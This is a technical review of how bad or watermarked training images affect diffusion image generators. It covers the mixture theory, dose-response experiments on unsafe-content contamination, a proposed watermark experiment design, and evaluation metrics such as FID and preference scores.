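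In *Decentralized Diffusion Models*, McAllister, Tancik and colleagues (2025) derived the same identity for flow matching with any number of groups and built a generator on it. They divided a collection into eight parts, trained a separate network on each, and trained another network to estimate the weights in the identity. The combined generator reached an FID of 10.52, compared with 12.81 for one network trained on everything. The eight networks have far more parameters in total, which probably explains the gain, but the result shows that the decomposition works in practice.

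A toy case shows how w behaves. Suppose that each image is a single number, that all good images are 0 and all bad ones 1, and that 1% are bad. The odds that a bad image lies behind z are then

w / (1 − w) = (0.01 / 0.99) · exp( (2z − 1) / (2σ²) )

At σ = 10, nearly all noisy values lie between −20 and 20, and w stays between 0.8% and 1.2% there. The estimate is therefore about 0.01, a hundredth of the way from the good image (0) to the bad one (1). At σ = 0.1, w is less than one in a million at z = 0.4 and more than 99.99% at z = 0.7. Generation therefore ends at either 0 or 1, reaching 1 in 1% of cases.

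Bad training images that are clearly distinct from the good ones produce a separate group of bad outputs and don't affect the rest. If 5% of the training pairs for a prompt have a watermark, an ideal model draws a full watermark on 5% of its images for that prompt, rather than a faint one on all of them.

In *Dynamical Regimes of Diffusion Models*, Biroli, Bonnaire and colleagues (2024) call the point at which generation commits to one group "speciation". To locate it, they copied a half-finished image and completed the two copies with independent random noise. With two equally large groups, copies made early ended up in the same group about half the time, and copies made late nearly always did. If the groups are compact and far apart, then by their formula speciation happens when σ is about half the distance between the centres, which is 0.5 in the toy case. A rare group separates later.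 If 1% of the images are bad, the odds at z = 1 become even only when σ has fallen to 0.33.

Bad images that differ from good ones only in degree don't form a separate group. Suppose good photographs have an average brightness of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.2, and bad ones average 0.4 with the same spread. Two equally large bell curves of the same width have separate peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart, and these are only half a standard deviation apart. With a per-prompt contamination of 30%, the average brightness of the outputs would fall from 0.50 to 0.47. Nobody could pick out a bad image, and the investigator would find the effect only by comparing averages over many outputs.

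### How noise hides the difference

Noise makes good and bad images more alike, and Daras and colleagues prove a limit on how different they can remain. Let P and Q be two distributions of images, and let D be their diameter, the largest distance between any two of the images. P_σ and Q_σ are the distributions after adding noise σ, and TV is the total variation distance from the previous section. Then

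TV(P_σ, Q_σ) ≤ TV(P, Q) · D / (2σ)

To prove the bound, we draw one image from P and one from Q, linking the draws so that the images are identical as often as possible. They then differ with probability TV(P, Q). If the images are identical, we add the same noise to both, so they stay identical. If they differ by a distance d, the bell curves of noise around them overlap, and we can choose the noise so that the noisy images differ with probability at most d/(2σ). Since d is at most D, multiplying the two probabilities gives the bound.

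For data between 0 and 1, the diameter D is 1. A total variation distance of 0.30 shrinks to at most 0.03 at σ = 5 and to at most 0.003 at σ = 50. Below σ = 0.5, the factor D/(2σ) exceeds 1, so the theorem gives no information.

The bound is weak for whole images because the diameter grows with the number of pixels. A 32 by 32 colour image has 3,072 values. If each ranges from −1 to 1, pure black and pure white are 2·√3072 ≈ 111 apart, and the factor is 0.69 even at σ = 80. At 64 by 64 pixels the factor is 1.39, so the bound rules nothing out.

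Mild damage is a much easier case. If every bad image is a damaged copy of a good one at distance d from it, the same proof limits the distance between the mixture and the target to ε · d/(2σ). A blur that changes each number in a 32-by-32 image by about 0.05 moves the image by only 2.8, so at σ = 14 the mixture's distance from the target is at most a tenth of the contamination rate. In practice less noise is enough. Daras and colleagues trained a classifier to tell noisy clean images from noisy blurred ones, and for a light blur its output was close to 50% by σ = 1.64. Masked regions needed far more noise. Colour shifts are also hard to hide, because they alter large-scale content, which is the last to disappear as noise increases.

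### Bias from bad images, variance from too few good ones

Leaving out the bad images also has a cost, because a denoiser that learns from fewer images makes larger random errors. Suppose that it has to learn a single average from 100 good images whose values vary with a standard deviation of 1. Its estimate will typically be off by 1/√100 = 0.1. Now add 9,900 bad images whose average differs from that of the good ones by Δ. The typical error becomes

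√( s²/n + (εΔ)² )

where s is the standard deviation, n the total number of images and ε the contamination rate, here 0.99. If Δ is 0.05, the error is about 0.05, half of what it was with the good images alone. If Δ is 0.5, the error is about 0.5, five times as large as before.

Daras and colleagues derive corresponding bounds for whole distributions in one dimension. The random error falls as the total number of images rises, while the bias is proportional to the share of bad images and falls as the noise level σ rises. If there are enough bad images, then above some noise level the error bound for the mixed set is lower than the bound for the good images alone. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they do not show where that level lies or prove that the mixed set does better above it. The section on blurred and damaged images covers the training method they built on this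 idea.

The argument matters most where good images are scarce. A builder with 100 million good photographs of common subjects has little random error left to remove for those subjects, but may have only forty photographs of pangolins, so even mediocre extra pangolin images could help.

### Why squared error gives large misfits so much pull

Robust statistics, the study of estimates from partly faulty data, describes contamination with the same mixture. *Robust Score Matching* (Schwank, McCormack and Drton, 2025) presents the Tukey-Huber model, in which each observation is correct with probability 1 − ε and otherwise comes from some other source. An estimate's breakdown point is the smallest share of observations that, if altered at will, could move it arbitrarily far. Altering a single observation is enough to do this to an average, while a median requires altering about half of them. If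 nine values are 10 and one is 1,000, the average is 109 and the median is 10. If the odd value rises to 10,000, the average becomes 1,009 and the median stays at 10.

A denoiser that minimises squared error learns averages. The slope of (D − x)² with respect to the estimate D is 2(D − x), so a training image x influences the estimate in proportion to how far x is from D, with no upper limit. With the absolute error |D − x|, every image has the same influence regardless of its distance from D, and the best estimate is a median.

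Training a denoiser is a form of score matching. The score is the direction in which a noisy image becomes more probable most quickly, and it equals (D − z)/σ². Schwank and colleagues made score matching more robust by averaging the data in blocks and taking a kind of median of the block averages. In statistical models much simpler than an image generator, their method did about as well as the standard one on clean data and far better on contaminated data.

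For images, the pull is limited because pixel values are bounded. If the denoiser's estimate is mid-grey, a pure white image differs from it by 1 in every pixel value and a typical photograph by about 0.5, so the white image pulls only twice as hard. Resistance to outliers also has a drawback in a generator, because an estimate that ignores small minorities would ignore the pangolins too. The section on blurred and damaged images returns to robust losses.

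### Networks that smooth over the gap

Biroli and colleagues explain that a generator with the exact denoiser for its training images would reproduce one of them in every run, unless the number of images were exponentially large in the number of pixels. Real generators avoid this partly because their networks learn a smoother function than the exact denoiser.

This smoothness can produce blends of good and bad images. In the toy case, w switches abruptly from 0 to 1 at low noise, but a network can only approximate this with a more gradual change. In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) trained a diffusion model on numbers clustered tightly around 1, 2 and 3. Some of the 100 million numbers it generated lay between the clusters, where there was no training data. These in-between numbers were rarer when the model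 had more training data. When the researchers moved the cluster at 3 to 4, far fewer numbers landed in the wider gap between 2 and 4. A model trained on 5,000 photographs of hands generated some hands with extra or missing fingers, which Aithal and colleagues attribute to the same effect.

Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues (2026), in *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models*, confirmed the cause in a similar one-dimensional test. They smoothed the learned function by penalising large network weights or by using less data, and both methods put more outputs between the clusters. For photographs of hands, they found a moderate correlation between the error in the learned score and the number of faulty images (R² = 0.44).

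Bad training images that closely resemble good ones are therefore the most likely to make the generator produce hybrids, such as images with half a watermark or a garbled logo. Bad images of very different subjects are more likely to remain a separate group in the output, as the ideal model predicts.

### Guidance

Guidance changes the proportions of good and bad images in the output. If exaggerating the denoiser's response to the prompt had its intended effect exactly, the probability of an image x would be proportional to

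p(x) · [ p(x | c) / p(x) ]^s

where s is the guidance scale, and p(x) and p(x | c) here stand for the training distribution as a whole and for the prompt, bad pairs included. Images gain if they are much more common with the prompt than without it.

Suppose a prompt has 10% contamination, s = 4, and the good images make up 1.8% of the whole collection, so they are 50 times as common with this prompt as in the collection. If the bad images are cats, which make up 2% of the collection, they are only 5 times as common with the prompt, and their share of the output drops from 10% to about 0.01%. If the bad images occur only with this prompt and make up 0.1% of the collection, they are 100 times as common with the prompt, and their share rises from 10% to 47%.

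The drop for the cats agrees with a one-dimensional test in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective* (2025), where strong guidance pushed samples away from the boundary between two conditions. But Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that the formula is only a loose approximation. They solved a simplified case exactly. In it, images for the prompt form several clusters, and images for the empty caption form a single cluster of the same width and shape, centred at an equal distance from all the others. Guidance magnified the differences between each cluster and the overall average. It also concentrated the samples, up to a limit, around the image that the model generates when the starting noise is zero. They observed both effects in large pretrained image models.

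Under guidance, a rare group of bad images would probably become rarer if it is far from that central image, but could dominate the output if it is close. The contamination rate alone isn't enough to predict which will happen, so predicting the effect on a guided generator requires testing it at the guidance scale users will have.

### Combinations that never occurred in training

Real generators often correctly draw combinations of subjects that never occurred together in training, even though the ideal model has nothing to reproduce for such prompts. Ge, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity*, trained a diffusion model on 28-by-28-pixel images of circles that varied in background (light or dark), circle color (blue or red) and size (large or small), giving eight possible combinations. The training set had 50,000 images of each of four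 combinations: a basic one and the three that differ from it in a single property. The model correctly drew all four missing combinations, including the one that differs from the basic one in all three properties.

Many functions would fit the four trained combinations but get the others wrong. Ge and colleagues argue that training tends to find the simplest function that fits, which treats the properties as independent. To test this, they trained small networks to return a three-number label unchanged. Networks they deliberately trained to get the missing labels wrong ended up with larger weights, their measure of complexity.

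The circles are an easy case, and the simplest function is not always the right one. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) describes diffusion models trained on faces of blond men, and of men and women with other hair colours, but not of blond women. When asked for a blond woman, the models got the gender wrong or blended the two properties incorrectly. Jeong and colleagues note that earlier successes came from scenes with a single object, with training sets that densely covered the possible combinations. In their own scenes with several objects, accuracy on missing combinations fell as the training set shrank.

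Because generators can recombine what they learn, a fault could also spread to prompts with a per-prompt contamination of zero. A generator that has learned a watermark from stock photographs of offices might add it to a picture of a horse, even if no horse picture in the training set had one.

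## Testing the effect by training models on different data

Formulas can't reliably predict whether a watermark learned from office photographs will also appear in generated images of horses. An investigator can find out by training one model with the watermarked photographs and another without them, then comparing the horses they generate. A dose-response experiment repeats this comparison at several contamination rates, or doses, and keeps everything else the same.

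Friedrich and colleagues gave the same prompts to 17 open generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of images judged unsafe rose by about six percentage points a year. The cause of this trend is unclear because the generators differ in size and design as well as training data. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained their own models for *No Safe Dose*, which reports the most complete dose-response experiment on a text-to-image generator so far.

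### One model, seven training sets

The model is PRX, an open flow-matching generator with 1.2 billion parameters. Every main run lasted 100,000 steps of 256 images each, with the same settings and random seed. The training images came from three public collections of AI-generated pictures, 7.94 million in all. LlavaGuard, an AI model that classifies images as safe or unsafe, flagged 96,000 of them (1.2%) in nine categories such as nudity, violence, weapons and self-harm.

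Friedrich and colleagues built seven training sets from this collection. One was the original collection, and another left out the flagged images. Two included extra copies of flagged images, which raised the unsafe share to 5% and 9.6%. Two were random subsets of 1 million and 100,000 images, with the share kept at 1.2%. The last had 1 million images, including all 96,000 flagged ones.

Each model then generated 10,000 images, one for each prompt on a fixed list. A thousand of the prompts were harmless. The other 9,000 were adversarial, or likely to elicit unsafe images, with 1,000 for each category. LlavaGuard judged the results, and three other automatic judges checked them.

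| Training images | Unsafe share | Distinct unsafe images | Average uses of each unsafe image | Outputs judged unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.9 million | 0% | 0 | – | 16.6% |
| 7.9 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 3 | 20.6% |
| 8.2 million | 5% | 96,000 | 13 | 25.5% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.4% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 26 | 21.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 26 | 26.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 256 | 23.5% |

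The average uses follow from the 25.6 million images that each run draws, counting repeats.

More unsafe training images led to more unsafe outputs. All four judges ranked the full-size models with 0%, 1.2% and 5% unsafe training images in the same order, but their estimates of the effect differed. Going from 0% to 1.2% raised unsafe outputs by 4.0 points according to LlavaGuard and by 1.8 points according to LlamaGuard-3, which gave the smallest increase of the four.

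Chance differences between training runs also affect the results. Friedrich and colleagues retrained the 0% and 1.2% models with four more random seeds and had each of the ten models generate the 10,000 images five times. The five models trained at 1.2% averaged between 21.6% and 22.0% unsafe outputs, while those trained at 0% averaged between 14.5% and 19.3%. Comparing only one pair of models could therefore have given an effect anywhere from about 2 to 7.5 percentage points. The average difference was 4.1 points, and the highest of the 25 rates at 0% (20.1%) was still below the lowest at 1.2% (20.6%), so the effect is very unlikely to be due to chance.

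The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they treat the 25 rates at each dose as independent, although the rates come from only five training runs. Treating each training run as one observation widens the interval for the 0% models from 16.7–18.8% to roughly 15–20%. In the published table of these rates, the first row also matches the first column at each dose, which looks like a copying error.

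### The share of unsafe images or their number

The first four rows of the table use collections of the same size, so the share and the number of unsafe images rise together, and we can't tell from these rows which one matters. If the number mattered, a company with ten times as many images would have to filter them ten times as strictly.

A matched-proportion comparison keeps the share of unsafe images fixed and changes the size of the training set. At a 1.2% share, the full collection contains eight times as many unsafe images as the 1-million-image subset, but the model trained on it produced slightly fewer unsafe outputs (20.6% against 21.5%, a difference that could be due to chance). The model trained on 100,000 images produced clearly more unsafe outputs (23.5%), although its training set contained only 1,200 unsafe images. Friedrich and colleagues attribute this to the small set's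 lack of variety.

A matched-count comparison keeps the number of unsafe images fixed instead of their share. The same 96,000 unsafe images gave 20.6% in the full collection and 26.2% in a collection of 1 million. Both comparisons are needed. The gap at equal counts shows that unsafe images have an effect, which equal results at equal shares cannot show alone. Shrinking the collection to 1 million at a constant share changed the result by less than a point, so the gap did not come from having fewer safe images to learn from.

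A higher share of unsafe images in the training data still means that the model trains on such images more often. Over 100,000 steps, it does so about 310,000 times at a share of 1.2% and about 2.5 million times at 9.6%. To separate the two effects, Friedrich and colleagues trained another model at 0.6% for twice as long. Doubling the exposure barely changed the share of unsafe outputs, which was 18.4% after 100,000 steps, 18.8% after 200,000, and between 18.0% and 18.9% at every checkpoint in the second half of training.

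By the end, the 0.6% model had been trained on about as many unsafe images, counting repeats, as the 1.2% model had in its normal run. The 1.2% model scored 20.0% on the same prompts. The two scores differ by 1.2 points, which is weak evidence that the share of unsafe images affects the score, since each score has a standard error of about 0.6 points. The 0.6% model was also trained only once, with half as many distinct unsafe images. The model's flat score over eight checkpoints is stronger evidence. Friedrich and colleagues limit their conclusion to a fixed training budget, which seems right.

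The rule may not hold for other kinds of bad data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) found that an attack on a language model needed about the same number of planted examples even with twenty times as much clean data.

The effect of contamination seems to level off as the dose rises. The first 1.2 percentage points of contamination added 4.0 points of unsafe output, the next 3.8 added 4.9, and the last 4.6 added only 0.9. Friedrich and colleagues fitted a saturating curve with a ceiling of about 27%. The curve has four adjustable parameters and there are only four different doses, so its good fit (R² = 0.94) is weak evidence for it.

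The two full-size sets with the highest doses also add only copies of existing unsafe images. The researchers drew these copies equally from all nine categories, so roughly 200 self-harm images fill about 80,000 places in the 9.6% set. The effect may have levelled off because the models had nothing new to learn from the copies. The change in category mix probably mattered less, because the 1-million set at 9.6% kept the original mix and gave nearly the same total.

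### Is it a 17-fold amplification?

Friedrich and colleagues divide the 20.6% of unsafe outputs by the 1.2% of unsafe training images and call the result a 17-fold amplification. The two percentages measure different things. The 20.6% comes from a list in which nine prompts out of ten are adversarial, and the effect appears only under those prompts:

| Unsafe share in training (full-size sets) | Unsafe outputs, harmless prompts | Unsafe outputs, adversarial prompts |
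|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.2% | 18.3% |
| 1.2% | 0.9% | 22.8% |
| 5% | 1.0% | 28.2% |
| 9.6% | 0.5% | 29.2% |

If only 1% of the prompts were adversarial, the 1.2% model would produce 0.01 × 22.8% + 0.99 × 0.9%, or about 1.1% unsafe images, so there would be no amplification. The unsafe training images alone can't explain the ratio, because the model trained without any still produced 16.6% unsafe images. Comparing the two models shows that contamination added about 4 percentage points on this list of prompts.

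Seshadri and colleagues had the same problem when they studied gender and occupations. Most of the apparent amplification disappeared once they counted only training images with captions like the prompts. Friedrich and colleagues do not report the equivalent figure, which is the share of contaminated images among training images with captions like each prompt. For a prompt that asks for nudity, that share is probably far above 1.2%.

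The result for harmless prompts is reassuring but imprecise, because an increase of half a point could go undetected with 1,000 prompts per model. The next section discusses this problem.

The effect of contamination also differs widely between categories. Weapons make up 37.5% of the unsafe training images, but raising contamination from 0% to 9.6% increased unsafe weapon images by only 0.8 points. The same change increased nudity images by 2.4 points and violence images by 2.1, although these categories make up only 27.9% and 14.3% of the unsafe training images. A filter that started with weapons because they are the most common category would therefore have left in the nudity images, which had a larger effect.

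### Unsafe images from a clean training set

With zero contamination, the model still produced 16.6% unsafe outputs, which is more than the total increase from adding unsafe images to the training data. Missed unsafe images are an obvious possible cause, because only LlavaGuard had classified the training set as clean. Friedrich and colleagues therefore rebuilt the set from images that all four judges considered safe, which removed another 14.7% of the pool. A model trained on the rebuilt set still produced 13.6% unsafe outputs.

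AI-generated training images are not the cause either, since a model trained on 1.5 million real web images, filtered by LlavaGuard, reached 23.1%. That set also had different captions and subjects, so the increase doesn't show that photographs themselves are worse. The researchers didn't train a model on a contaminated version of the set, so the effect of the amount of contamination has been measured only on AI-generated images.

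In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Friedrich and colleagues blamed the text encoder, which had been trained on its own web data. Changing the default encoder did greatly lower the rate at zero contamination, to 14.7% with CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version of CLIP trained to drop unsafe meanings. Raising contamination from 0% to 1.2% added between 3.4 and 4.1 percentage points with all three encoders.

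The revised paper no longer attributes the unsafe pictures entirely to the encoder. The researchers found the direction in the default encoder's output that best separates unsafe prompts from safe ones and removed it during generation, but the unsafe rate did not fall (16.8%, against 15.6% before). This rules out only one simple way in which the encoder could carry the information. Friedrich and colleagues now suspect that the generator combines harmless things it has learned into unsafe pictures, much as the models in the previous section drew combinations of colour and size they had never seen. A model three times as large had similar unsafe rates, 16.3% at zero contamination and 19.7% at 1.2%.

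Some of these images may not be unsafe. After 25,000 steps, the 0% model scored 33.5%, higher than any of the finished models. Its training data contained no flagged images, but it could not yet draw well, so LlavaGuard was probably flagging malformed pictures. The finished models draw better, but still far from perfectly. Since harmless prompts rarely led to flags, such false flags can't explain all of the 16.6%, but they could explain part of it.

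### Fine-tuning on safe images, and the cost of filtering

Developers usually fine-tune a model before they release it. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on Alchemist, a set of about 3,100 attractive pictures that all four judges consider safe. The unsafe rate rose in every model, by 4.0 to 9.6 points. The 0% model's rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3%, and its advantage over the 1.2% model shrank from 4.0 points to 1.3.

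Fine-tuning also widened the gap between the two models with 1.2% contamination, from 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points. After fine-tuning, the model trained on 1 million images was at 29.3% and the one trained on the full collection was at 26.6%. The finding that only the share of contamination matters therefore applies to pretrained models, but perhaps not to the models people use.

The researchers suggest that fine-tuning makes pictures more realistic, and that realistic pictures are more often recognisably unsafe. Overtraining may also contribute, since 20,000 steps used each picture about 1,650 times. Repeating the procedure on the SafeCLIP model damaged the images so badly that the judge flagged them for their artefacts. But a run of only 1,000 steps still raised the default 0% model's score by 8.7 points, so damage is unlikely to be the main cause.

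Removing the unsafe images did not measurably reduce quality. FID was between 27.7 and 28.1 for all four full-size sets, and the CLIP scores were nearly identical. But the filter removed only 1.2% of the images. The models were also trained on AI-generated pictures, while FID compares their output with real photographs, so the difference in style could easily hide a small loss in quality.

Filtering does more harm when it removes more of the training data. In *Pristine Models*, Sundara Rajan, Singh and colleagues (2026) chose eleven categories to exclude from CC12M, a web-crawled image collection. Six covered restricted content, such as weapons and copyrighted characters, and five were harmless categories added as a test. Together, the eleven categories made up about 38% of the images.

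When trained without images of restricted subjects, the model drew a restricted subject in response to 5.87% of the prompts that asked for one, down from 56.42%. On prompts unrelated to the excluded categories, its score on DPG-Bench, a test of how well images follow detailed prompts, fell from 84.21 to 79.30. Sundara Rajan and colleagues explain that a model also learns about light, shadow and camera angle from a picture of a rifle.

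### Adapting the experiment to watermarks

Other kinds of mismatched training data may affect a model differently from unsafe content. Captions usually describe the unsafe content of an image, so a model can learn to generate it only for similar prompts. Captions often don't mention watermarks, however. In that case, training doesn't teach the model to limit watermarks to particular prompts, and the effect could be largest for harmless prompts.

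In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, a judgment published by The National Archives, Stability AI accepted that it had trained Stable Diffusion on at least some images from Getty's websites, and that the model can produce pictures with Getty's watermarks. It argued that the watermarks appear only when users deliberately contrive to produce them. According to Simmons & Simmons' *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the court gave weight to Stability's control over the training data. The law firm Mishcon de Reya reports that Stability later removed watermarked images from the training data, and that the experts accepted this would not completely prevent watermarked outputs. Both parties ran experiments on finished models. Such experiments can show that watermarks appear, but not how their frequency depends on the training data.

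Research on invisible watermarks suggests that marks in training images can carry over to generated ones. *A Recipe for Watermarking Diffusion Models* (2023) hid a string of bits in training images and recovered it accurately from the generated images, although image quality fell as the string got longer. *Hey That's Mine Imperceptible Watermarks are Preserved in Diffusion Generated Outputs* (2023) found that marks carried over less well when many similar training images were unmarked. That study used tiny images, and a visible logo may behave differently, but the result is a good reason to test marks concentrated on one subject as well as marks spread across all subjects.

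A possible set of training runs looks like this:

| Images | Marked share | Marked images | What the run is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | 0 | Baseline |
| 1 million | 0.5% | 5,000 | Low dose |
| 1 million | 2% | 20,000 | Middle dose |
| 1 million | 8% | 80,000 | High dose |
| 4 million | 2% | 80,000 | Both matched comparisons |
| 1 million | 2% | 20,000, all showing offices | Spread to other subjects |
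| 1 million | 2% | 20,000, with captions that mention the mark | Effect of captions |

The 4-million set has the same share of marked images as the middle dose and the same number of them as the high dose, so one extra training run provides both matched comparisons. Training the middle-dose model for twice the normal length would test the effect of more exposure to the marked images.

If the collection contains 40,000 pictures of offices, half of them have marks in the office set. A model that reproduced its training data exactly would put marks on half of its offices and on almost nothing else. More marks on its horses than in the baseline would show that the fault spreads beyond offices.

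**Making the images.** The investigator should stamp marks onto clean images rather than collect watermarked ones. All sets of the same size then contain the same pictures and differ only in the marks, whereas adding unsafe images also adds new subjects. The stamps should vary in design, position and transparency, because a model may learn one repeated stamp more easily than real watermarks. The investigator has to write the captions before stamping, except in the set that tests captions, and has to resize and save every image the same way, stamped or not.

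The clean images should be checked for existing watermarks and should resemble the target. Hugging Face's *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (2026) compared a version of PRX trained on about a million photographs with one trained on about a million Midjourney pictures. Training on photographs gave a better FID (16.6 against 18.2), but training on Midjourney pictures gave better scores on two other measures of distance from real images. The results of a watermark experiment on AI-generated pictures might therefore not apply to photographs.

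**Keeping everything else equal.** The same report describes how the developers accidentally stored the model's weights at too low a numerical precision, which raised FID from 18.2 to 21.9. This increase is about twice the range of FID across the seven models in *No Safe Dose*. If such an error affected only some of the runs, an investigator could easily mistake the resulting difference in FID for an effect of the data. All runs should therefore use the same code, settings and hardware, and the investigator should save the full configuration of each.

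The baseline and the middle dose, at minimum, each need three training runs with different seeds, and more if the results vary as much as those of the 0% models above. Each trained model counts as one observation, no matter how many images it generates. All models should generate images from the same prompts and starting noise.

Stopping training too early can hide the effect completely. In *No Safe Dose*, the 0% and 1.2% models had almost the same unsafe rate after 25,000 steps (33.5% and 33.7%), and the ranking of doses by unsafe rate became stable only from 50,000 steps on. Training loss is a poor guide to when to stop, because it had nearly levelled off by 50,000 steps while the 0% model's unsafe rate was still falling, from 18.4% to 15.6%. Instead, the investigator should measure the watermark rate at regular checkpoints and decide before training starts to stop once the rate has stayed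 flat over several checkpoints in every run.

The test prompts should include ordinary requests, requests for something like "a stock photo of an office", and requests that mention a watermark. Reporting the results separately for each type of prompt would test Stability's argument that watermarks appear only when users write prompts designed to produce them. The detector's results on these particular models should also be checked by eye, because weak models may draw smudges that look like faint text.

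**Cost.** The 21 original pretraining runs in *No Safe Dose* took about 2,581 GPU-hours, or about 123 each. The seven runs above, with four repeats and one run of double length, would need about 1,500 GPU-hours. That would cost about $3,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, the price given in Hugging Face's *PRX Part 3* (2026). *PRX Part 3* also links to the open training code, but not to the exact datasets.

### A cheaper version with fine-tuning

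If this takes too much compute, the investigator can fine-tune copies of one finished model on small sets that contain 0%, 0.5%, 2% and 8% marked images. In *No Safe Dose*, 20,000 steps of fine-tuning took about 34 GPU-hours, so 1,000 steps would take less than two GPU-hours. With a set of 20,000 images, 1,000 steps use each image about 13 times, which avoids the extreme repetition of the Alchemist runs.

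The experiment needs a copy fine-tuned on unmarked images as a baseline, because fine-tuning on safe pictures alone raised the unsafe rate by 8.7 points. Comparing the other copies with the original model would have wrongly counted that rise as an effect of the new images. The dose effect is therefore the difference between the fine-tuned copies.

The starting model also matters, because a generator trained on web images may already be able to draw watermarks, in which case fine-tuning would only restore that behavior. Hugging Face's *Dose-Response C1 (8M-0%) (Seed 789)* offers one of the 0% models to people who accept its access conditions. The model's builders removed only unsafe images, so the investigator would first have to measure how often it draws watermarks.

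Fine-tuning trains the model on the marked images last and many times over, whereas in pretraining they are scattered among millions of others. A 2% share could therefore have a larger effect in fine-tuning than in pretraining. It could also have a smaller one, because a short run may not teach the model something new. Fine-tuning tests are most useful for builders who want to know whether a particular fine-tuning set is safe to use, and for choosing which shares of marked images to test by training from scratch. To draw conclusions about pretraining data, the investigator would still need to train at least a baseline and one contaminated model from scratch, ideally with several seeds each.

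## Choosing prompts and measures that can show the effect

A dose-response experiment will miss a real effect if the investigator tests the models on prompts unrelated to the contamination or scores the images with a measure that does not respond to it. An unfair comparison can also show an effect that the training data did not cause.

### Four groups of prompts, and some made-up words

The watermark experiment from the previous section, with marks on photographs of offices, needs four groups of prompts:

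- Ordinary prompts, drawn at random from what users type. They show how much the fault matters in practice.
- Prompts near the suspect material, such as "colleagues around a meeting table". The per-prompt contamination is highest here, so an effect should be easiest to find.
- Prompts that name the fault, such as "a stock photo with a watermark". They show whether the model can draw it at all.
- Unrelated controls, such as "a horse in a field". More watermarks here mean either that the fault has spread or that the models differ in some other way.

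The results for each group should stay separate, and each group needs several wordings. Seshadri and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women for "A photo of an attorney at work".

Prompts containing words the model hasn't learned make a useful fifth group. Most generators still produce an image for these prompts, often a fallback image that recurs across unrelated prompts. Simonen, Kiviniemi and colleagues (2026) studied these images in Midjourney, a commercial generator, in *An Exploration of Default Images in Text-to-Image Generation*. They wrote six kinds of prompts that were likely to contain unknown words, generated 440 images with a fixed random seed, and sorted them by eye. Ten images kept recurring, including a portrait of a woman with a bird on her head.

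They then searched 757,728 images that Midjourney users had made with prompts of fewer than 25 characters. They grouped similar images and kept only the groups with dissimilar prompts, which left 4,715 groups containing 36,243 images, just under 5% of the total. This percentage can't be applied to Midjourney as a whole, because most users write longer prompts and the figure depends on the researchers' cut-offs.

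None of the ten images from the first study appeared in the second. Simonen and colleagues had expected this, because users' images mostly have random seeds, and changing the seed changed the fallback image. Adding familiar words to a prompt usually made the fallback image disappear. An investigator comparing two models should therefore use short prompts and the same seeds for both.

Unknown words give the generator little information about what to draw, so its output may show tendencies that captions normally suppress. A watermark that captions never mention might well appear first in images made from these words. Simonen and colleagues link fallback images to gaps and biases in the training data, but they could not test this because they had no access to Midjourney's data. Some commercial services rewrite prompts before the generator receives them, which can hide fallback images.

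### What each measure responds to

| Measure | Gets worse when | Can miss |
|---|---|---|
| FID | The generated images as a set differ from the real ones | Images that belong to the wrong prompt |
| CLIP score | An image does not match its prompt | Small marks, blur, loss of variety |
| Preference score | People would probably like an image less | Faults in attractive images |
| Precision | Generated images are unlike any real ones | Kinds of image that the model never draws |
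| Recall | The model no longer draws some kinds of real image | A minority of bad images |
| Diversity score | Images for the same prompt look alike | Variety that nobody wanted |

FID pools all the images before comparing them. If a generator drew a cat for every "dog" prompt and a dog for every "cat" prompt, and the list had equal numbers of each, the pool would contain the same pictures and FID would not change, but the CLIP score would drop sharply. FID also combines quality and variety into one number, and *CADMA* (2026) recounts how this led researchers to develop separate measures of each.

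One remedy is to compute FID separately for each subject. *Learning from Limited and Imperfect Data* (2025) does this with 5,000 generated images per class, which is impractical for most investigators with a long list of prompts. A related measure, KID, is a better choice for smaller sets because it is unbiased, unlike FID, according to the survey *Text to Image Generation and Editing* (2025).

The CLIP score works on single images but is a weak measure of their quality. Aesthetic scores measure how good an image looks, but not whether it matches the prompt. In *EMoE* (2025), images made from Finnish prompts had an aesthetic score of 5.9 out of 10 but scored a poor −2.1 on ImageReward, which takes the prompt into account.

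ImageReward is a preference score, produced by a model trained to predict which images people will choose. Such scores also reflect people's biases. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, had 47 people rank faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but half were real photographs. Even between two real photographs, participants tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, including when the instructions asked only about image quality.

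The researchers then edited 100 photographs of faces, changing one of 40 attributes at a time, and scored the results with five preference models. In four of the models, attractiveness correlated most strongly with the score, at between 0.49 and 0.68. In one example, four preference models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) higher than an unattractive one from GPT-Image-2 (2026), even though the older model's image had visible flaws. Removing ordinary-looking people from a training set could therefore raise the preference score while moving the generator away from its target.

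Preference scores can also differ in the styles they favour. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025) found that PickScore, unlike HPSv2, favours dim lighting, simple compositions and muted colours. If a change in the training data makes images darker, the two scores may well move in opposite directions.

Precision and recall measure quality and variety separately. A network turns every image into a list of numbers, which is treated as a point in space. The program then draws a ball around each real image, just large enough to reach one of its nearest real neighbours. Precision is the share of generated images that fall inside at least one of these balls. Recall is the share of real images that fall inside at least one ball drawn the same way around a generated image. An outlier among the real images has distant neighbours and therefore a very large ball, so poor generated images may fall inside it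 and count as realistic.

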